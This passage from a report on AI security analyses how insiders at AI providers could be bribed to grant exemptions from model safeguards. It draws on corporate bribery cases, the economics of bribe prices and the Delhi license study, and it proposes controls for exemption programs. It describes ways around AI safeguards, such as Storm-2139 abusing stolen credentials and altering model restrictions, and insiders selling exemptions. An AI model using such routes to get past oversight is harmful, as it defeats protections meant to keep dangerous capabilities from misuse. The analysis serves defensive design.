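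Coinbase dates the copying to December 2024, but a class-action complaint described in another Fortune (2025) article alleges that a TaskUs worker in India began in September 2024. Coinbase's monitoring had detected agents opening records without a business reason in the months before the company received a $20 million ransom demand on May 11, 2025, BeyondMachines (2025) reports. Coinbase refused to pay and disclosed the breach four days later. In a filing, it estimated that repairs and voluntary repayments to customers would cost $180 million to $400 million, according to The Block's *Coinbase estimates $180M to $400M in costs tied to customer data breach* (2025). In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

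Peter Williams was much more senior. He became general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that develops exploits, programs that use software flaws to break into systems. The US Department of Justice says that over three years he stole at least eight exploit components meant only for the US government and select allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer.

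The sales earned Williams $1.3 million, according to Lawfare. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* puts the company's loss at $35 million and adds that the broker also paid him for support after the sales. SecurityWeek reports that Williams had blamed one of his own developers for a leak and fired him. In 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, and the US Treasury sanctioned the broker.

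| Case | Who paid whom | Known payments | Access used | How long it ran | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | An unlocking business paid call-center employees | Over $1 million | Unlock tool, later malware and hardware | 2012 to 2017 | A surge in requests, after more than a year |
| Amazon | Consultants to sellers paid employees and contractors | Over $100,000 | Tools for appeals, reinstatement and seller records | 2017 to 2020 | Management received a tip about bribery in 2018 |
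| Meta | Hackers, and perhaps firms acting for locked-out users, paid employees and contractors | Thousands of dollars in some cases | Account recovery tool | Unclear | Internal investigation |
| Coinbase | Criminals paid overseas support agents | Cash, total unclear | Customer records | At least five months | Monitoring caught some agents; a ransom demand followed |
| Trenchant | A Russian broker paid the general manager | About $1.3 million | Exploit components | Three years | Unclear |

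### What the cases have in common

Four of the five cases involved people in support or other routine jobs. Outsourcing seems to have been part of the problem at Coinbase, where the agents were abroad and some worked for another company. But the bribed workers in Bothell were AT&T's own employees, and Amazon's insiders included at least one in Seattle, where the company has its headquarters. Access seems to matter more than who employs the insider. These people had standing access to a tool or records that the buyer wanted, and they used it as an ordinary part of their work. Meta's security guards are the extreme example, since they could restore Instagram accounts even though guarding a building doesn't require it.

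Buyers rarely had to find every insider themselves. Fahd paid early recruits to identify colleagues who might accept bribes, and former Amazon employees knew both the company's tools and its staff. Such recruiters can serve many customers, which makes bribery easier for someone with no contacts inside the company. Dismissing a corrupt employee may also make their useful knowledge available to buyers, as happened with Kunju.

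The schemes at AT&T and Amazon continued after the companies removed insiders. The customers, recruiters and profits were still there, and so were other employees with similar access. Changing the system didn't stop Fahd either, but it forced him to pay for software and to produce the burst of requests that exposed him. A control that insiders get around can still be worth having if getting around it is more expensive or more visible than what they were doing before.

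Companies were generally slow to discover the bribery. Coinbase was probably the quickest, as its monitoring flagged some agents within months, but the criminals still obtained the data. The schemes were discovered in different ways. AT&T noticed an unusual number of requests, while Amazon's managers received a tip. In surveys of fraud examiners, tips are the most common way that fraud is discovered.

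The bribes were small compared with the damage. AT&T's insiders received about half a percent of what the company lost, and Williams's reported proceeds were under 4 percent of his employer's loss. A buyer decides what to offer based on their own profit and what the insider will accept, and need not consider the harm to the company or anyone else. A provider therefore can't assume that a dangerous exemption would be expensive to buy.

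### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Amazon case is the closest match for a corrupt exemption. In both, a company blocks certain customers or uses for safety reasons and trusts staff to judge requests to lift the block. Someone who vets customers for an AI provider could help an applicant write a convincing request and then approve it, as Amazon's insiders did with appeals. The provider might then earn revenue from the customer, so nothing would look wrong in its accounts.

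Demand for a model without safeguards could also resemble the demand in these cases. Some buyers would be criminals, but others might be security firms or laboratories that have a legitimate use and are impatient with the approval process. The cases of Amazon's suspended sellers and Meta's locked-out users suggest that such buyers will sustain a market for insider access, which criminals can then use too.

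The call-center workers in the Bothell case are only partly comparable to staff at an AI provider. Few people at a provider are likely to have permission to switch off a classifier for a customer. Engineers at leading AI companies earn far more than call-center staff, so they have more to lose, and colleagues would probably notice an odd change sooner than they would notice one more unlock request at a call center. The Bothell case is therefore weak evidence about whether such people would take a bribe. The Trenchant case is better evidence, because Williams was a senior manager with access to tools that the US government considered sensitive, and he sold them. One case can't establish how common this is, but it shows that seniority alone is not a sufficient safeguard.

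The call-center comparison fits a provider's contractors and vendors' staff better, since they are also numerous. Those covered by Anthropic's human-feedback gap could not have granted anyone an exemption, but they could have sold answers or shared a login, which resembles what the Coinbase agents did with customer records.

The comparison is weakest on volume. Each bribed unlock freed one phone, so Fahd needed roughly 1,000 a day on average over the life of the scheme. A single exemption can serve a customer for months, and the insider may have to act only once, so the record of exemptions would not show a surge like the one that alerted AT&T. A surge might appear in the customer's traffic instead, particularly if the customer resold the access to many others, as Storm-2139 did with stolen credentials, but a buyer with one project in mind would have no need to resell it.

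AI providers should also expect fewer useful complaints from outside than these companies received. AT&T lost money on every unpaid phone, honest sellers on Amazon had rivals to complain about, and Coinbase's customers knew when someone had robbed them. If a customer used an exempt model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital would know about the attack but probably not about the model, let alone the employee who had approved the exemption.

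A provider can at least end an exemption, although it can't take back answers the customer has already received. AT&T could not easily bring back a customer who had left with an unlocked phone, and Trenchant could not recall its exploits once the broker had copies.

### Schemes that nobody caught

All five cases became public, so they are a poor sample of insider bribery in general. The most obvious bias is toward large schemes. Suppose each improper act has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the scheme. A scheme with ten such acts has about a 1 percent chance of exposure, and a scheme with a thousand has about a 63 percent chance. If there were 100 of the small schemes and ten of the large ones, investigators would catch about one small scheme and six large ones. Anyone studying the court records would conclude that most schemes were large, even though more than nine in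 ten were small.

The numbers are invented, but the direction of the bias matters for AI because a corrupt exemption would probably be a small scheme in this sense. Sellers' consultants who watched the Amazon case also suspected there was much more to find. Jason Boyce, a former merchant, called it "just the tip of the tip of the iceberg" in BloombergQuint's *Amazon Ex-Employee Charged by U.S. in Merchant Bribery Plot*. He had worked in that market and may well have been right, but he gave no count.

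Whether a case becomes public depends on more than detection. AT&T sued, and Amazon supported a long federal investigation. Meta's dismissals became widely known because a newspaper obtained internal documents, and Coinbase made its announcement days after criminals threatened to publish the data. Without the leak or the threat, the public might have heard much less about either case. Insiders may also usually be more careful than these cases suggest, because people who leave fewer records of payments and messages are harder to prosecute.

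How selection affects the observed length of schemes is less clear. Schemes that are still running are missing from the sample, so the typical time to discovery could be longer than the cases suggest. But prosecutors have more reason to pursue a fraud that lasted years than one that a manager stopped in its first week, so it could also be shorter.

Court records also leave out most failed offers, because an employee who ignores a stranger's message or reports it to the security team rarely ends up in an indictment. The records show whom Fahd and the Amazon consultants recruited but not how many people they approached, so nobody can estimate from these cases what share of staff would accept a bribe.

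## What would it cost to corrupt an insider, and what raises the price?

A provider can estimate an insider's bribe price, which is the smallest bribe that would leave that insider better off for taking it. The standard way to calculate it goes back to *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974).

In the simplest form of the calculation, an insider who takes a bribe *b* has a probability *p* of getting caught, and loses an amount *L* if that happens. The expected loss is *p* times *L*. An insider who is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to them, accepts when

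*b* > *p* × *L*

The figures below are illustrative and don't describe anyone's actual pay.

| Insider | Loss if caught | Bribe price at 10% detection | Bribe price at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | $40,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Engineer | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |

The engineer costs 75 times as much to bribe because the engineer has 75 times as much to lose. The formula doesn't include the harm the buyer could do with the access. If the contractor and the engineer can both give away the same model, a buyer will bribe the contractor.

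The formula assumes that insiders keep the bribe even when the provider catches them. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017) instead assumes that a caught insider loses both the bribe and a job paying *w*, and could earn *v* elsewhere. The insider then accepts when *b* > *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*w* − *v*), where *p* is the probability of detection and *w* − *v* is the loss from dismissal. At 10 percent detection, losing the bribe raises the engineer's price only from $300,000 to about $333,000. At 50 percent, it doubles the price to $3 million. Recovering bribes therefore raises the price most for providers that already detect them often.

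A provider can also calculate how much an insider must stand to lose for a given bribe to fail. *The microeconomics of corruption* (Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo, 2016), a review of thirty years of research, reports a model in which this amount is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the bribe, where *p* is the probability of detection. To withstand an offer of $100,000, an insider must stand to lose $100,000 if the probability of detection is 50 percent, $900,000 if it is 10 percent, and $9.9 million if it is 1 percent, which is more than almost any salary could put at stake.

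### What goes into the loss and the probability

The loss is smaller than it first looks for many people. A dismissed worker loses only the part of their salary that exceeds what the next job pays, so a vendor's contractor who could find similar work within a week has little to lose. Most of the $40,000 in the example would have to come from fines or the risk of prison, and these count for less if the contractor lives somewhere that rarely prosecutes such cases. An engineer may lose unvested shares and the chance of working at any other leading AI company, but this loss is also smaller if the engineer is about to leave anyway.

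The probability of being caught, *p*, depends on whether someone finds the change, recognizes it as deliberate, and traces it to the right person with enough evidence to act. If a provider finds half of all improper changes, treats 60 percent of those as mistakes, and can prove who was responsible for half of the rest, *p* is only 10 percent. An insider who knows that colleagues usually blame odd settings on carelessness has good reason to feel safe.

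The bribe price also rises with the length of the exemption. If an improper exemption has a 2 percent chance each month of exposing the engineer who granted it, the bribe price is $60,000 for one month and about $646,000 for a year, because the chance of exposure accumulates to 21.5 percent. This assumes that nobody looks at an exemption after it has ended, which makes short exemptions cheap to buy. Auditors can raise their price by sampling expired exemptions as well as live ones.

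In the formula, doubling what an insider stands to lose raises the bribe price as much as doubling the probability of detection, but it usually costs the provider more. Raising pay so that each of 200 contractors has another $40,000 to lose would cost $8 million and raise the bribe price by $4,000 at 10 percent detection. Checking their work well enough to raise detection to 20 percent would increase the price by the same amount. Higher pay does have other benefits, such as attracting better staff.

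### What the calculation leaves out

Klitgaard (1998) calls corruption "a crime of calculation, not passion" in *International Cooperation Against Corruption*. He acknowledges that there are saints who resist all temptations and honest officials who resist most, but his description still fits some insiders poorly.

Loyalty and conscience raise the price, sometimes beyond what any buyer could pay, while grievance or political conviction can lower it to nothing. Someone who fears exposure of a secret or harm to a relative may also comply for a trivial payment. In a simple model, an insider complies when *b* + *T* > *p* × *L* + *m*, where *T* is what escaping the threat is worth to the insider and *m* is the money needed to overcome loyalty. When the grievance is strong enough, *m* is negative. Nobody can measure *m*, but the model implies that increasing the penalty has limited use against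 a person whose *T* is large.

The insider also acts on a belief about *p*, which may be wrong. An engineer who thinks the chance of detection is 2 percent when it is really 10 percent will accept $60,000, and the provider's monitoring will not have deterred them. Secret monitoring may catch such a person afterwards, but only monitoring that staff know about can affect the decision. Providers can tell staff that checks exist and that they catch people, without saying exactly where the checks are.

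Risk aversion raises the price. Suppose the engineer has $4 million, including the $3 million at stake, and values each doubling of wealth equally. With a 10 percent chance of detection, this engineer would need a bribe of about $470,000, compared with $300,000 for a risk-neutral one. But an insider with urgent debts might accept much less than the formula gives.

Insiders also differ in what bribe they would accept, and a buyer needs only one of them. Burguet and colleagues describe models in which some officials never take bribes while others respond to incentives. If one insider in a hundred would accept a given offer, the chance that a group includes at least one such person is about 10 percent for a group of ten and 87 percent for a group of 200. The cost of corrupting an insider is therefore the lowest price that anyone with the relevant access would accept, and giving more people that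 access tends to lower it.

The buyer still has to find a willing insider, and anyone approached might report the offer. If 1 percent of the strangers approached accept, 20 percent report the offer and the rest ignore it, a buyer who keeps asking has only about a 5 percent chance of getting an acceptance before somebody reports. If a recruiter who knows the staff can pick people of whom 20 percent accept and 5 percent report, the chance rises to 80 percent. This may be why the buyers in the AT&T and Amazon cases relied so much on current and former employees to recruit insiders. It also means that staff who routinely report offers can protect a provider even when a few of their colleagues are corruptible.

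### Klitgaard's formula applied to exemptions

Klitgaard offers a rough guide to which jobs attract bribes, rather than what bribe a particular person would accept. His formula is that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability (C = M + D − A). He expects corruption where a person or organization has monopoly power over something, can decide who receives it and how much, and doesn't have to answer for the decision. He applies this to private and nonprofit bodies as well as governments.

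An exemption process would be vulnerable to corruption if one team controlled access to a model with reduced safeguards, its staff decided from a conversation whether a customer seemed legitimate, and nobody reviewed their decisions. Written criteria would reduce the staff's discretion, and a later review of the evidence would make them more accountable.

Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* calls the formula "affirmatively misleading and therefore dangerous". Whether or not that verdict is fair, the monopoly term needs care here. Reducing monopoly helps when an official withholds something people ought to get. If several clerks can each issue a passport, an applicant who is asked for a bribe can go to another clerk. But an unsuitable customer should not get an exemption from anyone. If several employees can each grant one alone, the buyer can look for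 the employee who will accept the smallest bribe, so reducing monopoly lowers the price of corruption.

The opposite arrangement, in which an applicant needs permission from several officials, has a poor reputation in the economics of corruption. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed why in 1993. Suppose 100 firms value a permit at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. A single corrupt official would make the most money by charging $50, and 50 firms would pay. If the firms need two permits from two officials who set their bribes separately, each official charges about $33, because neither considers the bribes the other loses when a higher price drives firms away. The total rises to about $67, and only about 33 firms pay.

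When two officials set their bribes separately, ordinary business permits suffer because firms pay more and fewer of them open. For a dangerous exemption, however, the provider wants a higher total price and fewer buyers. This result depends on the officials acting separately, and people who work together may coordinate.

### Bribes that leave nobody to complain

Shleifer and Vishny also distinguish two kinds of bribe by whether the government receives its full fee. In the first kind, the official passes on the full fee and demands a bribe on top, so the applicant pays more than the law requires and has a reason to report the official. In the second kind, which they call corruption with theft, the official conceals the sale or undercharges, and the applicant pays less than the proper price. A trader who pays a customs officer $200 to overlook a $1,000 duty saves $800 and does not want the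 officer arrested.

They expected the second kind to spread more easily because the payer and the official both gain, so neither complains. A trader who pays the full duty will also struggle to compete with one who doesn't.

An exemption sold to an unsuitable customer is a bribe of the second kind, although the insider gives away the provider's protection rather than its revenue. Because no one complains about such a deal, *p* depends almost entirely on the provider's own checks and on colleagues noticing something.

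An employee at the same desk could also demand a bribe of the first kind, for example by delaying an exemption for a qualified vaccine laboratory until it pays. The laboratory would be a victim and might well complain. Such complaints are useful because an employee who extorts money from qualified applicants may also be selling exemptions to unqualified ones. Providers would receive more of these complaints if applicants knew how long an approval should take and whom to contact about delays.

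### Buying a driver's license in Delhi

The best evidence on how people buy their way past a safety check comes from driving licenses. In *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (2006), Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues followed 822 men who wanted a license in New Delhi and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group was offered a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a third of a monthly salary, for getting the license within a day of the legal minimum time. Another got free driving lessons, and a comparison group got neither. The researchers gave participants a surprise driving test after they got their licenses.

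In this working-paper version, the bonus group got their licenses about 18 days faster than the comparison group, which took 48 days on average. But 69 percent of the license holders in the bonus group failed the surprise test, compared with 61 percent in the comparison group and 11 percent in the lesson group. Failing meant that the examiner considered it unsafe to take the man on the road at all.

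Hardly anyone bribed an official directly. More than 70 percent of those who obtained a license hired an agent, a private go-between who dealt with the licensing office. Only 12 percent of those who hired one took the official driving test, compared with 94 percent of those who didn't. The comparison group spent an average of 1,127 rupees each, while the official fees were 450.

The researchers then sent trained actors to 224 agents with different stories, to learn which rules money could bend.

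| What the actor told the agent | Agents who said they could help |
|---|---|
| He could not drive and had no time to learn | 100% |
| He had no proof of age | 80% |
| He had no proof of residence | 50% |
| He needed the license before the 30-day minimum | 8% |
| He could not come back to the office for the paperwork and photograph | 5% |

Bertrand and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what a superior can verify. A superior can see from the file that proof of residence is missing, and can check the dates on two licenses to see whether 30 days passed between them, but can't easily tell whether the applicant could drive.

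The prices fit the bribe-price formula surprisingly well. Agents charged actors who couldn't drive only about 60 rupees more than those who could, on a normal price of about 1,280. They charged considerably more, if they agreed to help at all, when a document was missing, because that increased the official's risk of getting caught. An applicant who couldn't drive endangered everyone on the road but added almost nothing to that risk.

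Later accounts of the study differ in detail. Quartz's *Indians bribe their way through driving tests* reports that 23 percent of the people who used agents took the official test. The published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), reports that the lesson group was more likely than the comparison group to get a license, whereas the working paper found no statistically significant difference. Skill may have helped somewhat more than the earlier figures suggest. The main finding, that people could pay to avoid the driving test, is the same.

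The study suggests that the most important judgment in granting an exemption, whether the customer's purpose is genuine, is also the easiest one for an employee to sell. An employee can record a satisfactory interview that never took place, just as the Delhi office licensed men who had never taken the test. A registration number or an expiry date is harder to fake because a second person can check it. Providers could make the judgment harder to fake too by requiring evidence that somebody else can check later, such as a reference from a named official at the customer's organization.

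Delhi also shows how a check can create its own black market. Among people who took the official test without first hiring an agent, about a third failed, and their driving ability had almost nothing to do with the result. Those who failed had to retake the test or turn to an agent. Bertrand and colleagues think officials may have failed people arbitrarily to push them toward agents. Even among participants who had free lessons, 59 percent of those who got a license used an agent. Arbitrary refusals by an AI provider could similarly push good laboratories toward a black market.

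The Delhi study is better evidence about which rules bribery can get around than about how often bribery would happen at an AI provider. The Delhi offices issued hundreds of thousands of licenses a year, enough to keep agents in business. An AI provider grants far fewer exemptions, and its staff probably have more to lose.

### Pay and audits in Buenos Aires hospitals

If the chance of detection multiplies the loss from being caught, as the formula assumes, higher pay should deter bribe-taking most when the level of checking is moderate. It should add little where nobody checks, or where checks are so thorough that almost nobody would risk taking a bribe anyway.

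*The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tested this in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires. It examined the prices hospitals paid for identical basic supplies during a crackdown in 1996 and 1997. An unusually high price may mean that the buyer is taking a kickback from the seller.

Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months of the crackdown, then rose again but stayed 10 percent below their earlier level. In the first phase, when purchasing staff could expect the closest auditing, better-paid staff got no lower prices than others. In the last phase, when auditing had dropped to an intermediate level, pay that was 10 percent higher went with prices at least 2 percent lower (an elasticity above 0.20).

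The formula predicts this, and the researchers describe their results as consistent with Becker and Stigler's model. But prices are only an indirect measure of corruption, because staff who expected an audit may simply have bargained harder, with no kickbacks involved. *Pay for honesty*, a brief on Latin American hospitals from the anti-corruption research center U4, concludes that raising pay is likely to be ineffective where people generally go unpunished, and works best together with audits and prosecution. Generous pay is weak protection against corruption for an AI provider that rarely examines what its engineers do.

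The partial return of prices could reflect weaker auditing, or staff learning what the auditors looked for. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012), a review of the measured evidence, finds that corruption responds to incentives but that the effects of anti-corruption policies often fade as officials find other routes. The price a new control puts on corruption may therefore fall over time, so a provider should measure it again once people are used to the control.

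Heavier penalties can also do harm. *Corruption* (Banerjee, Mullainathan and Hanna, 2012) describes research on Italian public purchasing, where offices paid prices sometimes 50 percent or more apart for identical goods. Officers could negotiate on the open market or buy from an approved supplier at a published price, which they did not have to justify. Those who had been paying the most switched to the approved supplier when it became available, and they tended to work in the best-monitored offices. The researchers concluded that much of the waste came from fear of prosecution, because officers overpaid to avoid appearing to take kickbacks.

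Staff who vet an AI provider's customers could react in the same way. If approving a bad customer may end their careers while refusing a good one has no consequences for them, they will refuse too many good ones. More customers with legitimate uses will then be willing to bribe an insider for access, so the higher penalty will have raised both the insider's price and the demand. A provider can avoid some of this by punishing concealment and personal gain severely and honest misjudgments leniently.

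### When a deal is worth making

A bribe also has to be worth paying. Suppose access is worth *V* to the buyer, who loses it if the provider discovers the deal. Burguet and colleagues set out a model of a polluting firm and its inspector that carries over well. The firm and inspector can agree on a bribe only if what the firm expects to save exceeds what the inspector expects to lose, including any reward for reporting the firm honestly. For an exemption, the condition becomes

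(1 − *p*) × *V* > *R* + *p* × *L*

where *R* is the reward an insider would get for reporting the offer.

Suppose access is worth $500,000 to a buyer and there is no reward. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the buyer's expected value is $450,000 and the engineer's expected loss is $300,000, so a deal is possible. At 20 percent, the expected value falls to $400,000 and the expected loss rises to $600,000, so a deal is no longer possible. A higher chance of detection therefore makes access less valuable to the buyer and the insider more expensive. If the buyer needs only a single answer and gets it on the first day, detection only makes the insider more expensive, because later discovery takes nothing away from the buyer.

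Detection alone can't protect access held by the contractor. Even with a 50 percent chance of detection, the buyer expects to gain $250,000, while the contractor expects to lose $20,000. A reward for reporting offers would have to exceed $230,000 to close that gap. Smaller rewards still help against buyers who expect to gain less. At 10 percent detection, a $50,000 reward would raise the contractor's price from $4,000 to $54,000. But rewards can tempt staff to invent offers, and economists have modeled the related danger of officials who fabricate evidence against firms. Limiting what contractors can reach and how much any exemption allows is more reliable, because it leaves the contractor with nothing worth $500,000 to sell.

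Corrupt deals are also harder to make because neither side can enforce them in court. Whoever goes first, the buyer by paying or the insider by acting, may get nothing in return. Burguet and colleagues explain that repeated dealings can solve this, because each side keeps its word to preserve the arrangement. Moving staff between posts can disrupt such relationships.

Unfortunately, selling an exemption from safeguards requires much less trust than selling a stolen file. The buyer can check at once whether the exemption works and pay by the month, and the insider can end it if the payments stop. With a stolen file, one side has to hand over the whole file or the full payment first.

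A promise of leniency can even help corrupt partners trust each other. Normally neither can credibly threaten to report the deal, because both would be punished. If whoever reports it escapes punishment, the threat becomes believable, and each partner can use it to hold the other to the bargain. Burguet and colleagues cite this as one way a well-meant policy can make bribery easier. A provider can avoid most of the problem by rewarding staff who report an offer before acting on it, and promising less to those who come forward afterwards.

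### Who would pay

The clearest evidence of demand comes from a case that apparently involved no bribery. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four of the people it considered the main developers. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' login credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and altered what the services could do. Microsoft says the group then resold the access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities.

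Microsoft described an organized trade in which some members created the tools, others modified and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and users generated the images. People were therefore willing to pay for access to a commercial model with weaker safeguards, in large enough numbers to support specialists.

The case provides much less evidence of what buyers would pay for a bribed exemption. Most of the known customers wanted images, which are worth far less to each buyer than a working attack on a bank. But a reseller can sell to many small buyers. If 500 people each paid $50 a month, the reseller would take in $300,000 a year, enough to cover the engineer's bribe price at a 10 percent chance of detection and the contractor's many times over. The extra traffic would also be easier to notice, which would raise *p* and the bribe price.

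Storm-2139 did not need an insider because it could use exposed credentials. As providers and their customers protect credentials better, some attackers may try to corrupt staff instead. Credentials are still worth protecting, but a provider that closes one route should expect more attempts on the others.

Among the buyers with the most money, a criminal group might want help finding software flaws, and a rival company might want a restricted model's answers in bulk to train its own. No public evidence shows what either would pay, so a provider has to guess *V*, and it would be wise to guess high for its newest and most restricted models.

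### Open-weight models and other substitutes

A sensible buyer won't pay more for a bribe than the same result would cost by another route. The buyer could look for a jailbreak, steal a customer's credentials, apply for an exemption under false pretenses, or hire a human expert. The buyer could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines with as little oversight as if they had stolen the weights.

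Suppose a restricted model would be worth $1 million to a buyer, and the best open-weight model would be worth $700,000 after the cost of running it. The buyer would then pay at most $300,000 for access to the restricted model. That just matches the engineer's bribe price at a 10 percent chance of detection, so a slightly better open-weight model would end the deal. Substitutes lower the buyer's offer but leave the insider's price unchanged, because *p* and *L* stay the same.

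As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. An insider at a leading provider has little to sell to buyers whose tasks an open-weight model already does well. Storm-2139's customers, for example, would have less reason to pay for access to a commercial image generator if a free one met their needs. Some demand would remain, since large models need expensive hardware and some buyers lack the skill to run them.

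The remaining buyers are probably more dangerous on average. They want what only the newest models can do, such as finding software flaws that other models miss. Their offers should be highest when a provider has just built a model well ahead of the alternatives, and fall as open-weight models catch up. The group that got into Mythos Preview before any general release fits this pattern, although nobody is known to have paid.

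Early access is thus worth the most to a buyer, and offers are highest, when a provider first opens a new model to testers and partners. Detection may be weakest in those same weeks, because the provider's staff have had the least time to learn what normal use looks like. A provider could respond by keeping the first group small and checking its use more closely at first, then loosening the limits as comparable models become available elsewhere.

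## How should a provider grant legitimate exemptions to customers and partners?

A security firm that can get relaxed filters by applying has little reason to pay an insider for them. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the large cloud companies all offered official exemptions from some of their safeguards, mostly for cybersecurity work. Their programs differ in whom they admit and how much of the customer's activity they record.

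### The programs in late 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving a small group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Organizations lobbied for access for two months, and by early June Anthropic had extended it to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

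Security teams can now also apply for Mythos models through a standing three-tier program, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access covers authorized attacks that test an organization's defenses, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and allows up to 25 users.

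OpenAI launched its program as Trusted Access for Cyber and now runs it as part of its Daybreak product suite. The lower tier, Blue, reduces refusals on some general models. The higher tier, Red, extends this to the newest general models and adds specialized cyber models. The most recent cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. The reduced refusals are off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects, and even then they apply only to requests for which Daybreak is switched on.

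The cloud companies have their own rules. Microsoft lets every customer adjust how sensitive its content filters are, but requires approval to turn them partly or fully off. Customers need a separate approval to stop Microsoft from storing their prompts for human review. Google offers Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a model with its own logging terms.

| Program | Who qualifies | What the provider relaxes | What stays on | Who decides |
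|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Verified organizations; individuals for Defense Access only | Cyber safeguards, by tier | Safeguards in other fields, some cyber blocks, and data retention with exceptions | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Verified businesses and governments; individuals generally for Blue only | Refusals of cyber requests | Other safeguards and usage policies | OpenAI, then the customer's administrator |
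| Microsoft Foundry | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program | Content filters, or storage and human review of prompts | Automated review may continue | Microsoft |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Unclear | Cyber safeguards, judging by the name | Logs kept for up to 30 days in the customer's environment | Unclear |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says publicly which of its staff approve applications, or whether those people also have sales targets.

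### From request to approval

Larkfield, an invented company, has 14 employees who test hospitals' security by attacking their systems with permission. A provider's model keeps blocking this work, so Larkfield asks the provider to relax its cyber filters. Larkfield should apply in writing through the public route, stating what it wants to do, for which clients and with which staff. An insider may have helped write a corrupt request. Reviewers might notice signs of this, such as two unrelated applicants using the same phrases or an application addressing internal criteria the provider has never published.

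An unsuitable applicant can also keep reapplying until a reviewer approves them. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, which is fair to a firm that sent the wrong document. But if an unsuitable applicant has an independent 10 percent chance of approval each time, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is 65 percent. With Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access, ten attempts would take about 12 weeks. Reviewers can prevent most of this if they see earlier refusals and have to record what has changed. An approval that closely follows a colleague's refusal, with no new evidence, deserves a second review.

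The provider then checks who Larkfield is and whether it needs the exemption. Identity is easier to check. Anthropic asks organizations for a legal name, address and registration number. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must also have been in business for at least a year, have public information about its services, and employ two testers with recognized certifications. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers links to public registries and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

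Like the documents in the Delhi license study, this evidence is hard to fake. A provider can use it to confirm that Larkfield is a real testing firm, but can learn much less from it about whether Larkfield's staff will attack only systems they have permission to attack. For some of the security conditions, such as background checks on the customer's staff, the provider also appears to rely mainly on the customer's own declaration.

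A bribed reviewer might claim to have called a hospital without doing so, or accept papers from a company set up only to apply for an exemption. A colleague can catch this by calling a sample of references, using a number from the hospital's own website instead of the one in the application.

The next step is to set the exemption's scope. Larkfield needs relaxed cyber filters for nine testers in one workspace, and no changes to the biological filters. It also works for clients, which Anthropic's program doesn't cover by default. Larkfield would need further approval as a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and the hospitals receive only finished reports. An insider could sell a wider scope than the evidence supports, for instance by covering the whole company or quietly adding users later. An auditor can detect this by comparing the application with what the reviewer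 approved and what the system allows.

In Red Team and Specialized Access, Anthropic counts the customer's seats. If the customer exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it returns to the limit or below. This gives the customer's administrators their own reason to monitor the seat count.

Some applicants don't need an exemption. Anthropic lets enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 for anything else, such as a working attack. Anthropic is building similar products with security companies. Such products leave insiders with fewer customer exemptions to sell, although the companies that build them may still have direct access to the model.

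The people who decide whether to grant an exemption should earn nothing from the sale, and neither should their managers. Providers have a commercial interest in granting access. Axios points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from the wrong people. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access, which gives its reviewers a rule to cite when a large customer presses them.

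Microsoft and Google give more weight to the commercial relationship. Microsoft considers requests to turn off filters only from customers that have an account team or belong to an eligible program. Google exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement from human review by default, while customers on its standard online terms may have flagged prompts reviewed. Both rules are defensible because a company knows its managed customers better and large customers often have strict duties of confidentiality, but a criminal can also set up a company that spends a lot of money.

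If salespeople improperly influence approvals, the timing of decisions may show it. Approvals might cluster at the end of a sales quarter, or one account manager's customers might get decisions in hours when others wait two weeks. Either pattern can have an innocent cause, so the provider should read the files and interview the people involved before accusing anybody.

### The exemption register and the logs

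Once the provider approves Larkfield's exemption, someone other than the approvers should enter it in the exemption register, the single list of all live exemptions. The entry might look like this.

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named provider employee, and Larkfield's head of testing |
| Purpose | Authorized security tests for two named hospital groups |
| Safeguard reduced | Cyber blocking classifier, on one model |
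| Safeguards kept | All other classifiers, full logging |
| Users | Nine named testers in one workspace |
| Evidence | Contract, certificates, and who called the references and when |
| Approvers | Two named people outside sales |
| Expiry | 90 days after approval |
| Last check against live settings | Date, result and name of the checker |

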